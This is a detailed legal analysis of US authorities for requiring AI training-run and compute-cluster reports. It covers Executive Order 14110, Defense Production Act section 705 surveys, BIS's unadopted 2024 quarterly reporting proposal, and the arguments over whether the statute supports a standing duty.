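# Legal authorities for compelling compute and training-run reporting in the United States

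## What training-run reports are and what gives the government power to demand them

A training-run report is a notice to a government that a company is training, or plans to train, a large AI model. The training run is the computation in which the model learns its numerical parameters from data. Depending on the law that requires it, a report can cover the size of the run, the security around it, who holds the finished model and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computer installations may have to report those too. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 made such reports compulsory in the United States until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

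Restoring the reports requires a *reporting duty*, a legal obligation to give the government specified information at specified times, with a penalty for failing to do so. Congress had other purposes in mind when it wrote most of the laws that might authorize one. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President direct and study private industry for national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President regulate transactions involving a foreign interest after declaring an emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports. The hard question is whether any of these laws applies to an American company training a model in its own American data center.

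### Counting operations

A government first has to decide which companies must report, and it usually does this by counting arithmetic operations. *Training compute* is the total number of operations that a computer performs over a whole training run, often written in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from speed. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week at that rate it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Multiplying that total by the number of chips gives the compute of the run. A *computing cluster*, a set of machines networked closely enough to train one model together, has a capacity measured in operations per second. People easily confuse the two measures because their abbreviations are FLOP and FLOP/s.

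A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training starts. Training the usual kind of language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* gives 3.14 × 10^23.

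Heim and Koessler favor compute as a trigger for regulation mostly for practical reasons. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. Developers can easily calculate the amount before training a model, and a cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold excludes small firms automatically. Capability tests need a trained model and user counts need a released one, so both come too late. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter to show regulators where to look, and would leave the choice of safety measures to closer tests.

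Training compute is a crude measure of risk, and some of the 2024 advice on counting it is out of date. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes the growing relative importance since then of reinforcement learning, a further stage of training, and test-time compute, the computation a finished model uses to produce an answer. A threshold that counts only pre-training misses both. Counting every stage of training, as a recital of the EU's AI Act recommends, includes reinforcement learning but still omits test-time compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that imposes a duty based on test-time compute. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos's list of ways to get frontier capabilities while staying under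 a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of test-time compute.

When a rule only requires companies to submit information, a harmless model that crosses the reporting threshold means some paperwork for its developer. Dangerous models that fall below it are the bigger worry, because the government never hears about them.

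### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

Biden's order was Executive Order 14110, and its section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), is still the most detailed federal attempt at such a duty by executive order. Citing the DPA, the President directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" to report on an ongoing basis. Owners of large clusters had to report as well. The contents were these:

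- Any ongoing or planned activity to train, develop or produce such a model, including the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process.
- Who owns and who possesses the *model weights*, the learned numerical parameters that, with the model's architecture, make up a working model, and what protects them from theft.
- The results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on such tests, companies had to hand over the results of any they had run on help with biological weapons, discovery of software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.
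- From any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster: its existence, its location and its total computing power.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across many contexts, and learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (without human labels). A model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated hacking, and evading human control through deception.

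Companies cannot easily tell in advance whether their next model will fit that description, so the order set thresholds that applied until the Secretary set better ones. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned primarily from biological sequence data. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and the cluster had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

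The drafting was unclear in two places. The model threshold applied to a model that "was trained" with a given amount of compute, while the reporting duty extended to planned activity. The text setting the thresholds also did not mention dual-use models. Morrison Foerster's lawyers assumed that any model above the thresholds would meet the definition of a dual-use model. The drafters probably intended this, but compute alone does not determine the number of parameters. A model with five billion parameters can exceed 10^23 operations if it is trained on enough data, and it would still fall short of the "tens of billions" in the definition.

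Biden relied on IEEPA for a separate part of section 4.2, which covered foreign customers of American cloud companies. It directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Each report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Until Commerce chose its own test, a model was covered if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the 10^20 standard. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to give the provider the same information.

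### How the two thresholds fit together

The time a run takes is its total operations divided by the speed at which the cluster really works:

time = operations ÷ (operations per second × share of capacity in use)

At full use, a cluster exactly at the threshold needs 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold. No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Assuming 40 percent of that maximum, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. So the cluster report covered roughly any single site that could produce a reportable model within a month.

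A cluster a quarter of that size could do the same in just under four months, and the model would have to be reported but the cluster would not. A developer that spread its machines over two data centers, each too small to meet the threshold, would also have no reportable cluster. The cluster threshold hardly mattered for biological models, because a cluster at the threshold passes 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes at 40 percent use.

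The number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on which performance rating is used. Morrison Foerster estimated about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, using a rating of 1,979 trillion operations per second each. That is Nvidia's figure for "sparse" arithmetic, where the chip skips certain zeros. The rating for ordinary dense arithmetic is about half that, which puts the number closer to 100,000 chips. The order did not specify which rating to use.

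Data centers and models have since passed the reporting thresholds, though models did so more slowly. In November 2026, *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, put the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That is about 15 times the cluster threshold on the dense rating, enough to reach 10^26 operations in two days at 40 percent use. A Biden official had said, according to press reports cited by Morrison Foerster, that the model threshold should exclude the models of 2023 and cover the next generation. In the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the revocation. The study projected around 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with low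 and high cases of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

### Statute, order and rule

Reporting requirements can involve three kinds of legal instrument. A *statute* is a law passed by Congress, and it can bind private companies directly. An *executive order* is a written directive from the President, usually to federal officials. A *regulation*, or rule, is issued by an agency under rulemaking power granted by Congress. The agency must follow set procedures, but a valid rule can have the force of law, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains.

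The President cannot create a reporting duty just by signing an order. An executive order has legal effect only if it draws on the President's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for members of Congress. In UChicago News' *Trump's executive orders*, law professor William Baude calls an order a way to exercise legal power rather than a source of it.

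The leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (reproduced on FindLaw), also involved the Commerce Department and the DPA. In April 1952, with a steel strike hours away during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills. The DPA then contained a seizure procedure, but the government considered it too cumbersome for the crisis and relied on the President's general powers. The Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful. Justice Black wrote that the President's power to issue the order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the ...", and he found it in neither. Justice Jackson's concurrence, which later courts have followed more than Black's opinion, sorts cases by what Congress has done. The President's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorization, weakest when he acts against its will, and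 uncertain when Congress has been silent.

Executive Order 14110 had a stronger legal basis than Truman's order because Biden named statutes. But a court can still find that the named statute doesn't authorize the action, as happened recently with President Trump's tariffs. Trump imposed them under IEEPA, citing declared emergencies, and on February 20, 2026 the Supreme Court struck them down because IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains the reasoning. The equivalent question for training-run reports is whether the power Congress gave the President to gather information for national defense extends to making AI developers report repeatedly.

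Under Biden's order, the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" training-run reports. Companies therefore had no duty to report until Commerce demanded it, and Commerce needed statutory authority to make that demand, although Morrison Foerster described the order as placing direct obligations on private actors. The order did not specify which section of the Defense Production Act (DPA) it relied on. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) conclude from the order's wording and from officials' remarks that it was section 705, which covers obtaining information. A 2012 executive order had already delegated that power to Commerce.

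A President can generally revoke a predecessor's order by signing a new one, and Trump revoked Biden's instruction to collect reports this way on January 20, 2025, in Executive Order 14148. The powers Biden had invoked remained in place, whatever their reach. The new order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), called for a review of everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, but it left alone any authority that agencies hold by law, and the 2012 delegation is not on its list. Trump also told Congress that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, on which the cloud provisions rested, remained in effect.

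Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. By January 29, 2024, Commerce was requiring companies to report, according to its public statements. Later that year it surveyed developers and proposed a rule for regular reports. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. In February 2026 the Supreme Court decided the tariff case. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes that order as expanding voluntary oversight of advanced models without formal licensing.

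### What to ask of any authority

A statute that looks promising can still fail on a point the drafter overlooked. Six questions cover most of these problems, and section 4.2 explains why each matters.

1. Whom does it reach? Section 4.2 covered model developers, cluster owners and cloud companies with foreign customers, and it took two statutes to do it. A power over foreign transactions may be no use against an American company training on its own machines.
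2. What can it demand? Records that a company already keeps are the easy case. Plans for future runs are harder, and so are test results that the company would have to produce specially.
3. How often? A power to run an occasional survey is not obviously a power to require reports "on an ongoing basis".
4. Under what penalty? Section 4.2 named none, so any punishment for silence had to come from the underlying statute.
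5. With what confidentiality? A file listing where the largest clusters are and how companies guard their model weights would be very useful to a thief. The DPA part of section 4.2 contained no promise to protect it.
6. Until when? An order lasts until a President revokes it, which in this case took 448 days. A statute lasts until Congress repeals it or until its *sunset*, the date on which its powers end unless Congress renews them.

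## Issuing a reporting order under the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) lets the President demand information and reports from "any person", inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony. The President can use these powers "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, if the information is necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003 Congress clarified that the authority covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Department of Commerce uses this authority to run compulsory industry surveys, including one on AI in 2024.

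### From the statute to the questionnaire

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, sends out the questionnaires. The President delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce in 2012 (Executive Order 13603), and the Secretary passed it to BIS. Congress requires the President to first issue regulations ensuring that officials define the scope and purpose of each inquiry and confirm that no adequate data already exist elsewhere in government. BIS met this requirement with a rule in the Federal Register (2015), which created part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS and its predecessors had already been running such surveys since the mid-1980s.

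Usually another agency, often the Pentagon, asks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a study. BIS then has to make the checks required by part 702, which is on its website as *Industrial Base Surveys*. The check for duplicate data could cause trouble in an AI survey because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another Commerce office, tests models by agreement with their developers. A company could object that the department already has its results. If BIS could not get them from the center, it could answer that the 2015 rule lets it ask for information that another agency holds but cannot share.

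The next step is clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995. An agency that wants to ask ten or more people identical questions needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office. The agency publishes a notice and takes comments for 60 days, then submits the request to OMB and takes comments for another 30. If OMB approves, it assigns a control number, which the agency must print on the survey. The government cannot punish anyone for ignoring a survey that lacks a valid number.

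The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shortens the wait for approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) with a *generic clearance*, one approval that covers its industrial-base surveys as a group. BIS used to seek separate authorization for every survey, which could take a long time, according to its 2025 filing with OMB, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*. OMB still reviews each questionnaire, and BIS has to renew the clearance itself. BIS published the 60-day notice for the renewal in June 2025 and the 30-day notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), in August. The August notice estimates 28,000 respondents at 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours in total.

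A survey of frontier AI developers may need OMB clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act even if it goes to fewer than ten companies. OMB's regulations presume that a survey of all or most of an industry reaches at least ten people, and they treat any reporting requirement in a general rule the same way. If an official skipped clearance because only six companies would receive the survey, each company could have a complete defense for not responding.

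Once the survey is cleared, BIS sends it to each company with a letter that explains its purpose and sets the deadline. BIS chooses recipients by how likely they are to have relevant information, and even a remote connection to the industry is enough. An AI survey could therefore go to chip suppliers and data-center operators as well as developers. Under Part 702, a company that gives totals where BIS asked for specifics has not complied. Nor can a company withhold information because of a confidentiality agreement with a customer, which matters for cloud providers. Extensions generally last no more than two weeks, and requesting one does not suspend the deadline.

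BIS can also grant exemptions, including to companies with no physical presence in the United States and to those less than a year old. A well-funded new laboratory could conceivably conduct a reportable training run in its first year, and BIS would have to deny it the exemption to require a report.

### If a company refuses

If a company refuses to report, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena too, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Willfully failing to comply with section 705 or its regulations is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

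The fine under section 705 would matter little to a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The maximum may be higher than section 705 states, because the general federal sentencing statute allows fines of up to $200,000 on organizations for misdemeanors of this grade unless the specific law opts out, and section 705 does not. Even that would be small for such a company. Executives would worry more about prison, but prosecutors would have to prove that the failure to report was willful. A company that refused on its lawyers' advice, in an area where the law is unsettled, could at least argue that it was not.

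Contempt is a more serious threat because a judge can impose fines that keep growing until the company complies. It is also slow, because the company can first contest the subpoena and the government's whole interpretation of section 705.

Under section 705, the court can order a person to testify, produce documents, or both, but BIS's regulation describes a broader order requiring the company to submit the completed survey. A company might hand over its existing records but refuse to write new answers or to run a test whose results it did not already have. The government would probably then turn to section 706, which lets it seek, without posting a bond, an injunction enforcing compliance with any provision of the Act.

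### Two ordinary cases

The government can sometimes get most of the information it wants by threatening to compel it. In September 2021, during the global chip shortage, Commerce asked semiconductor makers and their customers to voluntarily answer questions about inventories, orders and bottlenecks by November 8. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned publicly that the department would compel answers if companies held back, and the DPA was the obvious means. Commerce received more than 150 responses, including from most of the large chipmakers. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC said it had not disclosed data on specific customers. If the survey had been compulsory and had asked for such data, BIS could have returned TSMC's response as inadequate.

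The survey that BIS and the Department of War launched on November 16, 2026 is compulsory from the start. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) describes a study of about 500 companies and other organizations involved in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. The two departments want to know why qualifying printed parts for military use is so slow and expensive. They are asking about capital spending, machine utilization, sources of metal powders and other feedstock, and software. They will use the answers to develop a strategy for making qualification easier. Section 705 is usually used this way, with one questionnaire sent to a list of recipients in a defined industry and a study produced at the end.

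### The AI survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first AI survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The survey was mandatory for companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models, and its questions covered what section 4.2 of the order required. BIS called it a pilot survey when it proposed regular reporting that September. Its 2025 filing with OMB lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys it had conducted under the generic clearance, alongside studies of flu vaccines, drug ingredients and older types of computer chips.

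The survey procedure has worked quickly for AI at least once. But such a survey can reach only companies that BIS already knows about, and the answers start to become outdated as soon as they arrive.

The survey form suited AI less well. BIS told OMB that it keeps open-ended questions to a minimum because they take respondents the most time and yield the least. In its comment on the proposed rule, the software trade association SIIA (2024) asked for more of them so that companies could explain their answers. It also pointed out that developers count training compute in different ways, and asked BIS to adopt the counting principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed on since the first survey.

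### The proposed quarterly reports

BIS published its proposal for a standing duty to report in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the survey regulations. Companies would have had to come forward on their own, whereas in an ordinary survey BIS identifies them.

The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons," meaning citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. They had to notify BIS if they were conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The same rule applied to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the order's capacity threshold, with its machines connected by data-center networking of more than 300 gigabits per second.

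The order had required only 100 gigabits per second. BIS's higher threshold would have excluded clusters built on the 200-gigabit links common with Nvidia's A100 generation of chips. The machines had to be "transitively" connected, so two machines counted as linked if a chain of fast enough connections ran between them through other machines. BIS also settled which chip rating to use by adding the words "without sparsity", so the lower, dense rating applied.

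Two other changes simplified the trigger. Any run above 10^26 operations required a notice, whether or not the model met the definition of a dual-use foundation model, although most of the follow-up questions still concerned models that did. BIS also removed models trained mainly on biological data from the rule, planning to cover them in a separate survey.

The draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but did not specify whether to add the stages together. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it was unclear whether these counted as one reportable run or as two runs that were each too small to report. The draft dropped the order's requirement that a cluster be in a single data center, but left unclear whether a fast link between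 two sites counted as "data center networking". BIS also defined "knowledge", which the draft's reporting requirements never use, but did not define "plans".

### Dates and deadlines

Notices were due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. An April 15 notice had to list everything planned up to October 15. BIS would then send questions. The draft set no deadline for sending them, but gave the company 30 calendar days to answer. The company had 14 days to fix any notice or answer that BIS found incomplete and seven days to reply to any request for clarification, with extensions possible. A company with nothing further to report still had to confirm this every quarter, but could stop after seven confirmations in a row.

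Quarterly reporting would have given the government useful warning of runs planned well ahead. A developer planning in March to start training in September would have reported in April, and BIS could have received its answers by late May. But a cluster at the threshold can finish a reportable run in about a month, so a developer could have decided on a run on April 16 and finished it well before the next report was due on July 15. BIS's explanation of the rule said that companies would also report activities from the past quarter. But the regulatory text asked them to identify activities planned for the next six months, and on a strict reading the finished run might never have appeared in a notice. A duty to notify BIS within a few days of deciding on a run, or before starting one, would have ensured that these short runs were reported.

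BIS justified each item as something the government needed to know about the defense industrial base. Manufacturers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so BIS said the government had to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether the models were reliable and secure, and had to prepare for adversaries using them. Covington & Burling's *Every Quarter, On the Quarter* (2024), a law firm's note to government contractors, took this to mean that officials might use the answers to pick models secure enough for national-security work. It is disputed whether a rationale about military supply can support a permanent reporting duty.

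### From a survey to a standing duty

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and that the new survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It planned to collect the reports under its existing generic clearance and argued that the clearance's overall estimate of 308,000 hours did not need to change. The survey's hours equal less than 2 percent of that estimate.

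Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours a year is about 333 hours each, some thirty times the 11 hours that BIS estimates for an ordinary survey. Each company's share would be larger if fewer companies reported. BIS had also described its surveys to OMB as collecting three years of past data and one year of estimates for a study, and the August 2025 renewal notice lists their frequency as "on occasion". A company that wanted to avoid quarterly reports could argue that OMB had never approved anything like them. BIS could have avoided that argument by seeking a separate clearance for the AI reports.

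BIS's earlier statements would also have made the proposed AI rule harder to defend. In the 2015 rule, BIS called surveys "one-time exercises". *Frequently Asked Questions* (Bureau of Industry and Security), written for recipients of one survey, says the survey is not an annual or repeated collection. On its survey page, BIS describes the forecasts it requests as speculative and meant for aggregate statistics, but in the AI rule it mainly wanted each company's forecast of its own next training run. These statements don't settle what section 705 allows, since the statute mentions "reports" and regulations, but they do show how far the proposal departed from established practice, and a court might well take that into account.

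The enforcement provisions did not quite fit either. Under Part 702, someone who fails to answer a survey or request they have received may face a subpoena or prosecution. A company that never sent its first quarterly email would not have received a survey or request, and BIS proposed no change to that part of the regulations. Prosecutors could still have relied on section 705, which makes it a crime to willfully disobey any regulation issued under it, but a careful drafter would have spelled out the penalty for failing to notify.

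### What was left after January 2025

Comments on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 three months later. It has not adopted the rule since. In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still showed part 702 ending at section 702.6. BIS does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal. A proposed rule is not binding, however, and no company has ever had to file a quarterly AI report under the DPA.

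The January 2024 survey had created no continuing duty to lapse, but after the revocation Commerce no longer had any obligation to ask again.

Commerce could still issue a reporting order under the Defense Production Act. The 2012 delegation and part 702 remain in place, and the additive-manufacturing survey shows that BIS is still using them. With a valid control number, BIS could send frontier developers another one-time survey without a new executive order or rule. Requiring quarterly reports would be harder because BIS would have to propose a rule again and respond to comments, this time without a presidential order behind it unless the President signed a new one. BIS could formally avoid rulemaking by sending a new "one-time" survey every three months, but recipients could fairly object that it was imposing its abandoned rule without the required process.

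## Whether section 705 can support a standing AI reporting duty

BIS could lose in court if section 705 does not authorize quarterly AI reports, even if the agency follows every step of the survey procedure. Congress let the President require only reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act.

Lawyers disagree about whether section 705 covers AI reports. Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, consider the main public arguments against requiring the reports dubious, although they find an indefinite reporting duty unusual and see possible executive overreach. Mehra argues in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025) that Biden had no authority to demand the reports. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, published Mehra's brief but did not adopt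 it as an official position. Bullock and colleagues list Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups among the other critics, and cite a February 2024 comment from 20 states. Morrison Foerster described the question in 2023 but did not answer it.

### Helping to administer the Act

Most of the wording favors the government. Because of the "or" in "necessary or appropriate", BIS would not have to show that a report is necessary, and Congress left the judgment of what is appropriate to the President. "Any person" is just as broad, since the Act has a separate term, "defense contractor", for companies with a federal contract to supply the national defense, and Congress did not use it in section 705. Even Mehra accepts that the language, taken alone, would give the President significant discretion to require reports from AI developers.

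Section 705 is limited to reports that help enforce or administer the Act, and the Act's other powers are mostly about supply. Title I lets the President put defense orders ahead of other orders and allocate goods and services. Title III lets the President pay for extra production capacity through purchases, subsidies and loans. On Mehra's reading, a report must serve the purpose behind those powers, which is to ensure that goods and services critical to defense are available. Section 4.2 of Biden's order was not part of any program to buy, subsidize or ration AI models.

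Mehra supports this reading with *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. President Clinton had issued an order about federal contractors under a procurement law that also gives the President wide discretion. Mehra reads the decision to require a clear connection, or "nexus", between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. The court set Clinton's order aside because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the case supports this reading only indirectly. But the government would have to show some connection anyway, because section 705 itself ties reports to the Act.

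In its 2024 Federal Register proposal, BIS tried to connect AI reporting to other powers in the Defense Production Act. It wrote that the answers would help the government decide whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model, which is the kind of support Title III exists to provide. BIS also wanted the government to be ready to make models available to defense manufacturers, which could be a use for Title I. This argument is reasonable because officials cannot sensibly decide whether to use either power until they know what companies are making. It would be odd if they could collect that information only after a program had begun.

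Section 705's sentence on industry studies also helps the government because it treats the study itself as a permitted purpose, so BIS can survey an industry without planning a subsidy or purchase. An opponent could reply that the word "includes" introduces an example of the existing power rather than a new one. That may be right, but a study would still be lawful if it concerned American industry's ability to support the national defense.

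### AI and the definition of national defense

The Act defines national defense as programs for military and energy production or construction, homeland security, stockpiling, space, certain assistance to foreign nations, and "any directly related activity". The definition also includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. AI could come under several of these headings, although the definition does not mention it.

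Military production is the simplest basis, and BIS relied on it in 2024. The argument is stronger now. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026) states that by February 2026 Anthropic had a Pentagon contract, other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had agreed to them for classified work. Those companies would struggle to argue that their models have nothing to do with military supply.

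A developer with no government customers would have a better argument. Congress defined the "domestic industrial base" as domestic sources that provide, or could reasonably be expected to provide, materials or services for national defense. It defined a "domestic source" by the work a company performs under a federal contract. Read literally, the two definitions could leave out a laboratory that has never sold anything to the government. But section 705 refers to the "United States industrial base", which is not the defined term, and it lets BIS question any person.

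The safety questions in Biden's order fit under other headings. Homeland security includes efforts to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorism, which could cover reports on whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons. Critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems, and reports on a model's hacking ability could help the government protect them. Emergency preparedness is a weaker basis. Morrison Foerster explains that it means measures to prepare for a hazard to civilians or limit its harm, and Mehra notes that hazards can be man-made. But the DPA counts only activities under title VI of the Stafford Act, the federal disaster-relief law, and a BIS survey is not one of those.

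Mehra argues that Congress confined national defense to tangible matters and to immediate or foreseeable threats. The definition contains neither limit, and it includes "cyber-based" assets, which are hardly tangible. Mehra also cites the definition's history. It covered military and atomic energy operations in 1950, and Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Mehra sees a steady concern with concrete crises in this history, but it also shows Congress repeatedly widening the definition. Because Congress did so by statute each time, an opponent could argue that the definition should not cover AI until Congress amends it again.

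Mehra also objects that Biden's order was about ethics, discrimination, jobs and the labeling of AI-generated content. Those aims appear in the order's opening statements, but section 4.2 covered weapons, hacking and the theft of model weights, and BIS justified its proposal on grounds of military supply. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Mehra thinks a President could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, as long as the order addressed specific threats and tangible defense needs.

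### No shortage and no emergency

AI is not in short supply. Mehra notes that the AI market brought in more than $214 billion in the year or so after Biden signed the order, and considers this inconsistent with the proper use of the Act.

Other parts of the Act do depend on scarcity. Under section 101(b), the President cannot use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that the material is scarce. Section 301 authorizes loan guarantees to reduce "current or projected shortfalls". Congress attached no such condition to section 705, which makes sense because nobody can project a shortfall without information about supply.

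The critics' point that AI is not a national emergency fails for a similar reason. Section 705 does not require an emergency, as Bullock and colleagues note, and the Act refers to peacetime several times. However, when President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the Act in 1992, he complained that collecting industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. Bullock and colleagues do not treat the statement as binding, but they take it as a sign that Biden's use of section 705 was unusual. The complaint has carried less weight since 2003, when Congress wrote industry studies into the section. The Commerce Department had also already assessed the AI sector in peacetime, in 1994.

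### Defense supply or safety regulation

Opponents have a stronger argument when they say the reports were safety regulation under another name. An early version of this argument, which Bullock and colleagues quote from press coverage, was that the Act is about production, not restriction. Stated that simply, the argument is unconvincing because a reporting duty restricts very little. A developer that had reported could still train and release whatever it liked. Mehra responds that disclosure slows development and so harms national defense, but the paperwork BIS expected was a small burden for companies of that size.

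Bullock and colleagues also argue that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding or machining. They cite a 2018 BIS study of the supply chain for the Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft, which includes more than ten pages on physical security and cybersecurity. Questions about how a developer protects its model weights closely resemble that precedent.

The C-17 is directly connected to the defense industrial base because the Air Force flies it, but questions about whether a commercial model can copy itself or help a terrorist mainly concern harm to the public. To connect those questions to the industrial base, BIS had to argue that adversaries might use such models and that the defense industry needed to prepare. A court could accept that argument, though it would also justify questions about almost any dangerous product.

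The reporting threshold also makes BIS's explanation less convincing. BIS said the threshold exceeded all or virtually all models then in use, so the models that defense companies were already buying would mostly have gone unreported. A study of military supply would normally begin with those models. BIS could answer that it was looking at the next generation, but it had taken the threshold from an order that was largely about safety. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo further weakened the explanation in January 2024, when she described the first survey as a way to make companies share their safety data each time they trained a new large language model, so that the department could review it.

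A defense study can produce information useful for safety, and section 705 does not forbid officials from learning it. The vulnerable questions are those with no defense use. An official planning a new survey would do well to have the Pentagon request it and explain how it plans to use each answer.

### One study or reports without end

The text of section 705 can be read to allow repeated reports. It refers to "reports" and "the keeping of such records", and it lets the President require them by regulation, which normally stays in force until an agency changes it. In its declaration of policy, Congress also wrote that agencies should "continuously assess" the industrial base in peacetime as well as in emergencies. BIS used similar language in 2024 when it said progress in AI required "an ongoing assessment".

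The policy declaration is weaker support than it appears. It applies to agencies responsible for national defense acquisition, which means the Pentagon much more than Commerce. A statement of policy also does not create a power to demand anything from private companies.

Past practice is a bigger problem, because BIS's surveys have been one-time exercises. Bullock and colleagues regard a semipermanent system for gathering information as new. Decades of surveys are good evidence that BIS may send AI developers a questionnaire, but poor evidence that it may require reports every quarter for as long as a company keeps training large models.

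The government could rely on section 705's general power to require reports instead of the sentence about studies, but it would then have to explain how each quarter's reports help administer the Act. A rule that collected reports for a fixed period, for regular assessments of AI supply that the Pentagon used, would probably fit the text. BIS's 2024 proposal would have been much harder to defend because it had no end date and did not commit BIS to producing any assessment. Mehra would also raise the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for agency powers of vast economic or political significance, although a reporting duty for a small number of large companies is modest by that standard.

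### Existing facts and new tests

The powers in section 705 all depend on the information existing or the company being able to compile it. A developer knows how many chips are in its cluster, who holds its model weights and what its red-team tests found. Its plans for the next training run are in its budgets and schedules. It may have to calculate the training compute, but BIS routinely asks for calculations and estimates in its surveys.

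Requiring a developer to run a new test is a different kind of demand. To find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, a developer may have to hire biologists, design tasks for them and spend weeks on the work. The government could argue that an accurate report is impossible without the test. But the power to require reports does not obviously include the power to order whatever work would make them more informative.

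BIS mostly avoided this problem in 2024. It proposed to ask for red-team results, and its explanation referred to testing "that the company has conducted". But a developer that runs no tests has no results to report. BIS could partly fix this by asking which dangers the company had tested for and why it had skipped the others. Those questions concern existing facts, and they might encourage testing, since few developers would want to tell the government that they had never checked whether their model helps with biological weapons.

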